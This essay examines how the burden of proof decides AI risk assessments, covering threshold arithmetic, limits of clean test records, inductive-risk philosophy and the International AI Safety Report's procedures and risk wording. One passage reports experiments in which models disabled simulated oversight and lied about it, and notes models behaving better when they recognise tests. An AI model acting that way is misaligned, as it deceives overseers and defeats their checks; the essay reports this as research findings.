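# How the burden of proof shapes what AI risk assessment panels conclude

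## What a burden of proof is and when it decides an assessment

A burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence on a disputed question, and the side that carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The idea comes from law. A court has to give a verdict even when nobody can establish what happened, so the law decides beforehand which side carries the burden. Expert panels on AI risk face the same difficulty, often with fewer written rules. Governments, the United Nations and AI companies have all asked such panels whether AI systems could do serious harm, and the evidence often neither establishes the harm nor rules it out. In those cases, what a panel reports depends on whether its members think someone has to show harm or show safety.

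The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The default conclusion is what a court or panel reports, or does, when neither side has met its burden. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the default is acquittal. In an ordinary civil suit, the claimant carries the burden, must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

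An AI panel follows a proof-of-harm rule if it treats a system as acceptable until someone shows it is dangerous, and a proof-of-safety rule if it treats a system as dangerous until someone shows it is acceptable. A panel can follow either rule without stating it. If it reports that it found no evidence of serious harm, and everyone carries on as before, it has followed a proof-of-harm rule.

Lawyers also divide the burden into a burden of production, the duty to put forward enough evidence for a question to be considered, and a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince whoever decides it. Different parties can carry them. A defendant who pleads self-defence to a murder charge has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to persuade the jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the killing was not self-defence. If nobody produces any evidence on a question, the jury does not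 consider it. In *R v Acott* (1997), a man convicted of murdering his mother argued that the judge should have let the jury consider provocation. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed the appeal because there was no evidence of anything that had provoked him.

The two duties can fall on different parties for AI as well. A law might require a company to run tests and hand over the results, but leave a regulator to show that the results indicate danger. A panel may never consider a hazard that nobody has studied, whatever rule it would have applied.

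### The decision threshold

A panel that gives a yes-or-no verdict can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is the error of treating something safe as dangerous, and a miss is the error of treating something dangerous as safe. Suppose the panel puts the probability of danger at p. If it clears the system, it risks a miss, and its expected cost is p × C_miss. If it calls the system dangerous, it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Calling the system dangerous is the cheaper choice when

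p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it is 1/20, or 5%. Blackstone's maxim is that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to the criminal standard.

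In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) worked through the same kind of calculation for a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, which means a 20% chance of falling in. If an afternoon's skating is exactly as good as a dunking is bad, the skater should try the ice, because 20% is well under the 50% threshold. If the water is deep and nobody is about, so that an accident would be 19 times as bad as the skating is good, the threshold drops to 5% and the skater should stay on the bank.

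A panel that puts the same 20% probability on an AI system being dangerous can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Under a proof-of-harm rule with the civil court's standard, the panel calls a system dangerous only if the probability is above 50%, so it clears this one. Under a proof-of-safety rule that requires 95% assurance, it calls any system above 5% dangerous, so it stops this one. The allocation of the burden changes the verdict only when the probability falls between 5% and 50%. The panel would clear a system at 2% and stop one at 70% under either rule.

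How often the burden of proof decides an assessment depends on the standard of proof. If the side with the burden had to show only that its claim was more likely than not, it would matter who carried the burden only at an exact tie. If that side had to prove danger or safety with 95% probability, the burden would decide every case in which the probability of danger was between 5% and 95%. An argument about who should carry the burden therefore also needs to specify the standard.

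The formula has three limitations. It assumes that someone can measure the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm on one scale, though different people usually bear them. A company loses revenue to a false alarm, while a miss may harm strangers. The formula also allows only two verdicts, when a real panel can often ask for more tests. Finally, it requires a probability, and Jeffrey noted that many statisticians think there are no reasonable grounds for assigning one in many cases.

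The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a criterion for such cases, minimax, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the only choice is between two verdicts, and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the minimax verdict is "dangerous" unless the evidence rules out danger altogether. Jeffrey thought minimax too cautious to be useful as a general rule, since it assumes the worst of all possible worlds. He granted that such caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when. The precautionary principle is one attempt to do so. It is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm.

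### What a clean test record can show

For rare failures, the arithmetic of testing suggests that a panel's evidence would often leave it in the contested range.

If a system's true failure rate per test is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 tests is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so a system that passes all 300 has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When n is large, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. But a system that fails once in 10,000 tries would also pass all 300 tests 97% of the time, so the result provides little evidence about whether that is the true rate.

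| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean tests at that rate | Clean tests needed to put the rate below this, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

Suppose the system will handle a million requests and each failure is serious, so nobody would accept more than one failure in 10,000. It had no failures in 300 tests, so nobody has shown harm. Nobody has shown safety either, because that would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. On these same results, the system passes under a proof-of-harm rule and fails under a proof-of-safety rule.

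*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this arithmetic, which bounds a failure rate from zero observed failures, to statistical work of 1934 and 1983. It credits Littlewood and Strigini (1993) with the point that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials. AI developers now publish test results as grounds for release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to red-teaming, which means attacking a model with hostile prompts to see whether it produces something harmful. For a harm that turns up once in 100 prompts, 299 clean prompts keep the chance of a wrong clearance below 5%, so AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough. For rare categories of harm, existing benchmarks are too small by orders of magnitude.

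Kaur's set-up also connects the test log to the panel's 20%. It compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and an acceptable rate half as high, and calculates how far a clean record should shift the odds between them. A panel that begins at 20% and must get below 5% to clear a system would need 310 clean tests if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, about 3,100 if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 31,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. At the lowest of these rates, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds by less than 3%, while a single harmful output nearly doubles them. When harm is this rare, tests of ordinary size can raise the panel's estimate substantially but can barely lower it. If a panel starts in the contested range and the harm is rare, clean results will usually leave it there, and the allocation of the burden will decide the assessment.

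Kaur concludes from this that tests of this kind stop being informative when the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. The calculation assumes at most 100,000 trials and requires only that a clean record halve the odds of elevated risk. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, falls below that rate, because the base rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. But Kaur argues that for any danger that does, other kinds of evidence would have to meet the burden of proof.

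Running more prompts is also an inefficient way to gather evidence. If a skilled attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000. If the attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed attacks provide less evidence than that single one. Kaur offers these rates as illustrations, not measurements, but they suggest that a party that must show safety should spend its money on tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones.

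All these numbers assume that the tests are independent of one another and resemble real use. The tests don't resemble real use if the model recognises them and behaves better during them, and they aren't independent if a set of 300 prompts is really ten prompts, each worded thirty ways.

A count of zero can also mislead because an effect that has vanished and an effect that nobody had the chance to observe look the same on an aggregate chart. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an instance from its own experiments on how models behave when their tools rarely fail. At the three rarest settings, 90 experimental cells recorded no tool failures because the random schedule had too few trials to produce any.

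One remedy is to set the tolerated error rate in advance and compare it with an upper limit on the actual rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether a method for evaluating AI raised false signals. The method raised none across 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on its false-signal rate. This was below the preset tolerance of 20%, so the protocol returned a verdict of "safety confirmed". With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have failed.

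*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) turns the idea into a stopping rule. As testers run the system, they keep recalculating an upper bound on the probability of meeting a kind of failure they have not yet seen. Once the bound drops below a chosen threshold, they may stop testing and the developer may deploy. This is a pure proof-of-safety rule, because the bound starts at 100% when the testers know nothing about the system. The mathematics does not supply the threshold, so somebody still has to choose it.

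### The null hypothesis as an allocation of the burden

Statistical tests have their own burden of proof. A researcher retains a default claim, called the null hypothesis, unless the data count strongly enough against it. The researcher sets a significance level, often 5%, which caps the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The significance level does not cap the chance of retaining the null hypothesis when it is false. That chance depends on how large the true effect is and how much data the researcher has.

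If the null hypothesis is "this substance is harmless", the 5% cap applies to false alarms, and a small sample can make misses frequent. If it is "this substance does at least a given amount of harm", the cap applies to misses, and a small sample produces false alarms. In the example of the 300 clean tests, zero failures are no evidence against "the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000" and far too weak to reject "the failure rate is more than 1 in 10,000", so the researcher retains whichever of the two was chosen as the null hypothesis.

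If researchers start by assuming that an AI system is dangerous and cannot reject that assumption, they report that they "cannot rule out" a danger. Readers can easily mistake this for a report that the tests found one. If researchers start by assuming that the system is harmless and cannot reject that, they report "no significant effect", which readers often take to mean that there is no effect.

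*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) describes how this affected research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Laboratories typically gave each dose to 50 to 100 animals. A central study used 50 female rats per dose and found no significant increase in liver tumours at the lowest dose. Some scientists took this as evidence of a threshold, a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. But a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% increase in the cancer rate. Even if untreated rats never developed tumours, a true 1% effect would leave a group of 50 with no tumours about 60% of the time. The apparent threshold could just as well have been the limit of what the study could detect.

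For a given test, lowering one error rate raises the other. Only a better test lowers both, and testing can be expensive. Douglas cites a price of about $3 million for a two-year study with 200 rats. She points out that in regulation, too many false positives lead to overly strict rules, which harm industry, while too many false negatives lead to overly lax rules, which harm public health. The conventional 5% significance level strikes a balance between these harms, whether or not anyone intended it to.

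### Inductive risk, and whether experts can stay out of the decision

If the amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be, then experts who declare the evidence sufficient seem to be making a moral judgment. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of this argument. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. Accepting one therefore means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic detonation, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction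 would follow, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is Carl Hempel's term for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas extended the argument from the final verdict to the steps leading to it. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the rat study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists reread its liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and the tumour counts changed each time. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation. Pathologists who read every borderline slide as benign will tend to underestimate the danger, and those who read every one as malignant will tend to overestimate it. Hiding the dose from them would not have fully solved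 this problem, because most of the borderline cases were at the two higher doses, where the livers showed visible signs of poisoning.

Background assumptions can also set the burden of proof. Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has a harmless dose. Research on radiation, which can start a tumour with a single hit on one cell, led US regulators to assume that chemicals that damage DNA have no harmless dose. Dioxin appears to promote existing cancers without damaging DNA, so an assessor could start from either assumption, and that choice determined what the other side had to disprove.

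The best-known reply is that experts should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Jeffrey gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that has tested free of live virus. Whether the evidence is good enough to accept that the batch is safe depends on whether it will be given to children or to pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve either the doctor or the vet badly, while one who gives both the same probability lets each apply their own threshold.

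Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that to announce a probability of p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which raises the same question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not "accept" any statements, including those about probability, but he considered the objection one of the most serious against his view. He also conceded that physics books do not print a degree of confirmation beside each law.

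*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) repairs the reply by no longer requiring experts to give probabilities. They can give a range, show how the result changes with the significance level, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. Betz imagines a frank scientist who tells a government which consequences of a policy she can exclude and which remain possible, and then says that elected decision-makers should choose how much risk to run. Douglas had objected in later work that even a statement of uncertainty might be wrong, so someone must still judge it accurate enough. Betz answers that experts can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. At the extreme, they can report complete ignorance, and that report is not itself in much doubt.

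Several philosophers have argued that advisers cannot avoid value judgments this way. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers have to communicate in particular forms and that, for practical reasons, they cannot avoid making value judgments when they fit their beliefs to those forms. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. How far to hedge seems to be one of these trade-offs, because a panel that says less is wrong less often but is also less useful.

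The dispute continues. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, maintain that the argument from inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientific knowledge is fallible, and that letting social values set evidential thresholds would weaken the justification of scientific conclusions. They separate whether a scientific claim has enough support from whether to act on it. That separation suits a research field better than a risk panel, because a panel exists to inform action.

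A panel can follow Betz and hedge its findings if it has room for qualifications and a reader willing to make the decision. A company committee that must either release a model or hold it back doesn't have that option. Even when a panel can hedge, doing so tends to move the burden of proof to the reader's decision without removing it. For example, an expert who writes "A catastrophic failure is possible, consistent with what we know" is very unlikely to be wrong. But an official who assumes that systems are acceptable until someone proves otherwise will read that sentence as permission to go ahead, and one who assumes the reverse will read it as a reason to stop.

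### Four ways an allocation acts

The burden of proof most visibly affects inconclusive cases, as in the examples of the 20% estimate and the 300 tests. It can also shape an assessment before anyone votes, by determining who gathers the evidence. A developer that runs no tests benefits under a proof-of-harm rule, because it produces nothing that anyone could use against it, whereas under a proof-of-safety rule every missing test counts against it.

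*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, draws on Judge Weeramantry's reasoning at the International Court of Justice when New Zealand tried to continue its case over nuclear tests. He argued that where the damage might be irreversible, the burden of proof should fall on the party causing the threat, since that party may hold most of the information about it. The paper would shift the burden to AI developers on the same ground, because they ought to understand the threat from their products before selling them. This argument is good for information that developers have or could get. But when failures are so rare that no feasible number of tests would reveal them, shifting the burden creates no new knowledge and only requires developers to stop.

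The allocation of the burden of proof can also determine what a system is compared with. A developer may defend a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through a safety case for an AI that helps to evaluate tenders. Because there is no answer key for this task, the paper uses marginal risk, which is the risk when a person and an AI do the work together minus the risk when two people do it. Suppose the two people make errors in 4% of cases and the person with the AI in 3%. The marginal risk is negative, so the system passes. The same system would fail if the developer had to show an error rate below 1%. A critic who has to prove that AI makes matters worse and a developer who has to prove that it is safe are therefore using different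 baselines, and both can have correct figures.

Finally, the allocation of the burden determines who dissents. Suppose five panel members put the probability of danger at 3%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. With a threshold of 50%, four of them clear the system and the member at 70% writes the minority view. With the same estimates and a threshold of 5%, four call the system dangerous and the member at 3% dissents. The member at 20% is in the majority both times, first to clear the system and then to call it dangerous. Both thresholds produce one dissent, so counting dissents reveals little about how far apart the members' estimates are.

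### How panels record minority views

What happens to the member at 70%, or at 3%, depends on the panel's procedure. Some panels require unanimity and others vote by majority. Many say they work by consensus, which usually means that no member objects strongly enough to block the decision, though usage varies. When seven pathologists re-read the dioxin slides in 1990, they could not agree on how to classify them and took votes. Douglas points out that the published account used "consensus" for any result that at least four of the seven supported.

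Disagreement that survives the procedure can reach readers in several forms:

- A footnote puts the objection beside the sentence it concerns, sometimes with the objectors' names. A summary that drops the notes drops the objection too.
- An appendix gives dissenters room for their reasons, at some distance from the conclusions that most people will read.
- A separate opinion, the form that judges use, is a signed argument that stands on its own and that later readers can cite. Weeramantry's point about who holds the information comes from a dissenting opinion, and lawyers were applying it to AI three decades later.
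- A vote count gives the size of the minority without its reasons. "At least four out of seven" gives even less, because it covers both a 4–3 split and a unanimous panel.
- A range of estimates shows how far apart the members are. It does not show how many sit at each end, so "3% to 70%" fits one outlier as well as an even division.
- A general disclaimer states that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the report. Readers learn that somebody may disagree with something, and have no means of finding out who, about what, or how strongly.

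## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. It covers the capabilities and risks of these systems and ways to reduce the risks. The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The UK Government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

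Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that their team of more than 30 people wrote the latest edition and that outside specialists read early drafts. An Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a full draft. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated the panel's members. The writers had full discretion over the text and used the comments "where appropriate".

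The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. The firms that would have to supply the evidence under a proof-of-safety rule now comment on the draft, although the writers can ignore the comments.

### Who decides when the panel disagrees

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for disputes. The chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to consensus. If the panel can't reach it in meetings, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

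The principles do not define consensus. No panel member can block the text, so consensus can't mean that nobody objects strongly enough to do so. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, member governments approve the summary line by line. Suppose the five panel members from the previous section, whose estimates ran from 3% to 70%, could not agree on whether to call a system dangerous. Under the UK Government rules, the chair would apply their own threshold in the main text, and the members with the lowest and highest estimates could ask for a footnote.

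The report handles disagreement in the wider research community differently. Its principles require the main text to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. This leads to sentences like "some experts think X, others think Y", with citations instead of names. The principles also require the report to stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

These procedures covered only the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and the government was to review them before any later report. In describing how they made the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues mention no option for panel members to record a differing view.

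### The dissent of May 2024

The interim report has a page of differing views just before the glossary. Both entries on that page are from Ciarán Seoighe, who was Ireland's panel member.

In one entry, Seoighe objected that the tone was too negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as undecided, but thought the language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He worried that this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers.

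In the other, he asked that future editions also assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people receive, and that they cover regulatory remedies as well as technical ones. He called it a significant omission that the report did not discuss human rights assessments, which would reduce risks before anyone developed or deployed a system.

Seoighe disputed no fact in either entry. His complaint about tone concerned the effect on readers and has no direct bearing on who should prove what, but his request about human rights does. An assessment before development makes the developer produce evidence before anybody has shown harm, which is a step towards a proof-of-safety rule. The only dissenter on record therefore thought the report too gloomy and also wanted developers to do more before release. A count of dissents would have hidden this, and a reader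 who saw only the complaint about tone would probably have misjudged his views on regulation.

The interim report took a position on the burden of proof, and no panel member recorded an objection to it. The report's conclusion invoked the precautionary principle on the grounds that AI's impact would probably be profound and its progress might stay rapid. It argued that the principle implied an urgent need to build consensus and to spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. This is a mild use of the principle, since it supports research and discussion without requiring anyone to hold back a product. The conclusion of the 2026 edition does not mention the principle.

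One named objector is also a poor measure of how much the contributors disagreed. In the same conclusion, they wrote that they still differed on questions both minor and major, and Bengio added in a note that the field was far from consensus on many important questions. Recording a dissent was optional, and most of those who disagreed with something evidently either chose not to record it or were writers and advisers who were not offered the option.

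Seoighe was still on the panel for the next edition. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warned against fatalism and stressed that people's choices would determine AI's future. The published text doesn't show whether Seoighe's note prompted this, since the interim report had already made a similar point. He had also asked for wider coverage, but the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly because a new United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. It includes rights assessments as an example in a table of methods.

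### One missing country

The January 2025 and February 2026 editions both have general statements instead of a section for differing views. In the 2025 edition, the contributors repeat that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and a disclaimer states that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

Bengio and colleagues report that contributors differ on how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They also report "a high degree of convergence" on core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts expected, the evidence for several risks has grown, and risk management is getting better but is still insufficient. A panel member who put the chance of catastrophe at 3% and one who put it at 70% could both agree with all of these findings,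 but whether a government should act depends on the answers to the questions that contributors still disagree about.

The United States was also absent from the panel for the 2026 edition. The panel had 30 national members in January 2025, including Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. It still had 30 countries that November, when *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) reported on technical safeguards. By February 2026 it had 29, with no other country missing from the earlier list.

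*Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a commentary, quotes Bengio as saying that the US had commented on earlier drafts but "declined to sign" the finished report. The commentary's own theory is that the US government wants no constraints on AI, and it cites the American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. But the report imposes no constraints, and TIME found it unclear whether the government objected to the content or was simply retreating from international cooperation.

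Bengio called the decision largely symbolic. He seems to be right about the procedure, since no government could have stopped publication. The loss is more serious for readers, because the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, by a count that Bengio and colleagues cite, and its objection is unexplained. If its nominee had asked for a footnote, readers would know whether the objection was to a fact, the tone, the burden of proof or none of these. The 2024 procedure had no signing step, so it didn't provide for dissent by refusing to sign, and such a refusal conveys even less than a general disclaimer.

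### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risks too early and waiting too long for evidence. Bengio and colleagues argue that acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage. The choice is unusually hard for AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Developers also hold much of the relevant evidence and keep it private.

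In January 2025, Bengio described the danger of early action as measures that might be ineffective or unnecessary. A measure is unnecessary if the danger it addresses doesn't exist, but it can be ineffective even when the danger is real. The executive summary and introduction of the 2026 edition mention ineffective and harmful measures but not unnecessary ones.

The threshold formula in the previous section does not cover bad remedies, since it assumes that calling a system dangerous averts the harm. Suppose instead that a measure costs K whatever happens and that, if the danger is real, it prevents a harm H with probability e. If p is the probability of danger, the measure is worth taking when

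p × e × H > K, or p > K / (e × H).

If the harm is 20 times the cost of the measure and the measure always works, the threshold for acting is 5%. If the measure works half the time, the threshold is 10%, and if it works one time in ten, it is 50%. A government that doubts its measures will work therefore needs much stronger evidence of danger before it acts, even if its view of the danger has not changed. Research that makes a measure more effective reduces the evidence needed.

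### Whether a report without recommendations can be neutral

A report can avoid recommending policies and still favour one side on the burden of proof. Betz argued that scientific advisers can stay neutral by being frank and leaving the choice to governments, and the same argument supports the view that a report can be neutral on both policy and the burden of proof.

At least one passage is neutral about the burden of proof. Shortly before the January 2025 edition came out, OpenAI published early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note, writing that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out" major new or immediate risks. Whether readers require proof of harm or proof of safety, they can tell from the note that it was missing.

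The evidence dilemma is less even-handed. The International AI Safety Report poses it to governments, which can act or wait. While a government waits, developers keep releasing systems, as they would under a proof-of-harm rule. One could equally pose the dilemma to a developer, who may release a model too early and hurt people, or wait for conclusive evidence of safety and deprive them of something useful. In that version, the model would stay unreleased by default.

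The January 2025 edition came closer to setting the two rules side by side. Bengio listed systems that might ease the dilemma, including some that trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. The first is a proof-of-harm rule and the second a proof-of-safety rule, though he used neither name and expressed no preference.

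The 2026 edition sometimes makes recommendations, although its conclusion describes the report as "not prescriptive about what should be done". In its section on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the report states that to avoid catastrophic harm, developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". This recommendation puts the burden of production on the developer but does not settle who carries the burden of persuasion.

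The report sets a low bar for including a risk. Bengio and colleagues caution that inclusion does not imply that a risk is likely or severe, or that it calls for a policy. A risk with some laboratory results and a plausible mechanism can therefore take up several pages without anyone having to show that it will happen. This is sensible for a review of the evidence, but it means that readers cannot judge from a section's length whether the risk has met any standard of proof.

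Neutral wording matters more when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and the 2026 edition gives reasons to think that it usually doesn't. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, so a developer could not meet a strict burden of showing safety. Researchers outside the companies would struggle to meet a strict burden of showing harm, because they often lack the access and money to study the most capable models.

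### How the 2026 edition words three risks

The implied burden changes from one risk to the next.

| Risk | Wording | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse with AI-generated content | The harms are "well-documented", but data on how common they are is "limited" | Anyone who needs to show that the harm is large |
| Help with biological weapons | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" | The developer, who has to add safeguards |
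| Loss of control over present systems | They "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Anyone who suspects that the danger is already here |
| Loss of control over future systems | Likelihood, nature and timing "remain uncertain" | Nobody clearly, though the writers raise the case for early preparation |

Crimes that involve AI-generated content most easily meet a proof-of-harm burden, because one verified incident is enough to show that a harm exists. Bengio and colleagues cite executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters and people who sent money after mistaking a cloned voice for a relative's. Such incidents do not establish how large the problem is. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But most of the evidence comes from databases of reported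 incidents, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to come forward. If a government waited for reliable statistics before acting, this underreporting would favour inaction.

On biological weapons, the burden of proof falls on the developer instead. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices make such weapons. Under a strict proof-of-safety rule, the companies would have had to withhold the models. Here the default was to release them with filters on what users could ask and what the models could answer. A burden of proof puts much less pressure on a developer when failing to meet it means adding safeguards than when it stops a launch.

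The exact claim also varies within the edition. The section on biological risks states that developers could not exclude the possibility that a model might "meaningfully" assist novices. The executive summary and the conclusion omit the word "meaningfully". This matters considerably because no test could exclude the possibility that a model would be of *some* help, as any chatbot is if it explains how to sterilise laboratory equipment. To judge whether help is meaningful, somebody has to set a threshold.

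The direct evidence on biological risk was mixed. One model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A recent trial found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, and their results were generally not statistically significant. Some experts think the real obstacle is the physical work and the materials. Better evidence may be hard to get legally. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish what they find, risk violating national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. If critics had to prove the harm, they would need experiments that they might not be allowed to run.

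The 2026 executive summary states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. A year earlier, Bengio had attributed the same view to a "broad consensus". The 2026 wording drops that attribution and does not allow for a possibility that the tests failed to rule out.

There were grounds for more caution. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Elsewhere they warn that risks are not necessarily low just because testers who attack a system find none. In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. If the writers had used the biology section's wording here, they would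 have written that tests had not ruled out the capabilities.

But the flat wording has a reasonable defence. The writers had positive evidence that the systems could not do the things in question. AI agents lost track of long tasks. The best models succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and less than a quarter of the time at those that take four hours. To copy itself, a system would have to rent computing power, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks this requires. Loss of control would require many such abilities to work together over a long period, whereas a novice trying to make a weapon might need only good advice. The claim about loss of control may well have met a proof-of-safety burden at a moderate standard.

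If evidence of inability met the burden of proof, it did so only temporarily. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025. The length of software task that models could complete had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate a limit of two and a half hours rises to more than eight hours within a year. A developer or panel that relies on inability as evidence of safety therefore has to keep updating that evidence.

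For future systems, the International AI Safety Report cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. This follows the "range of estimates" form of recording disagreement but gives no estimates, and the citation counts don't show how many experts hold each view. The report adds that managing the risk "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". So anyone who doubts that a present system is safe has to show that there is a danger, while governments may have to prepare for the dangers of future systems before anyone has shown them.

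### Risk compared with what?

A company that cannot rule out "meaningful" help needs a baseline for comparison. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher in the 2026 writing group, is among those who argue for measuring a model's risk against what existing technology already allows. The difference is the marginal risk, which the previous section used in its example of an AI that evaluates tenders. For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues define it as how much a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose.

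The reasoning is that a release is responsible only for the harm it adds. If anyone can find the same instructions in a library or get them from an older model, withholding the new model prevents no harm. Withholding it also sacrifices benefits, because open-weight models let researchers without large budgets study AI, let developers adapt it to neglected languages and let people keep sensitive data on their own machines. If an assessment counted every dangerous answer against a model, including those a search engine would give, nearly every model would be rated dangerous.

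This marginal baseline shifts the burden of proof in the developer's favour. Under a proof-of-safety rule, a developer has to show only that its model adds little to the help already available for building a weapon, rather than that the model is unlikely to help anyone build one. Under a proof-of-harm rule, a critic has to show not only that the model gives dangerous help, but also that the internet and older models do not.

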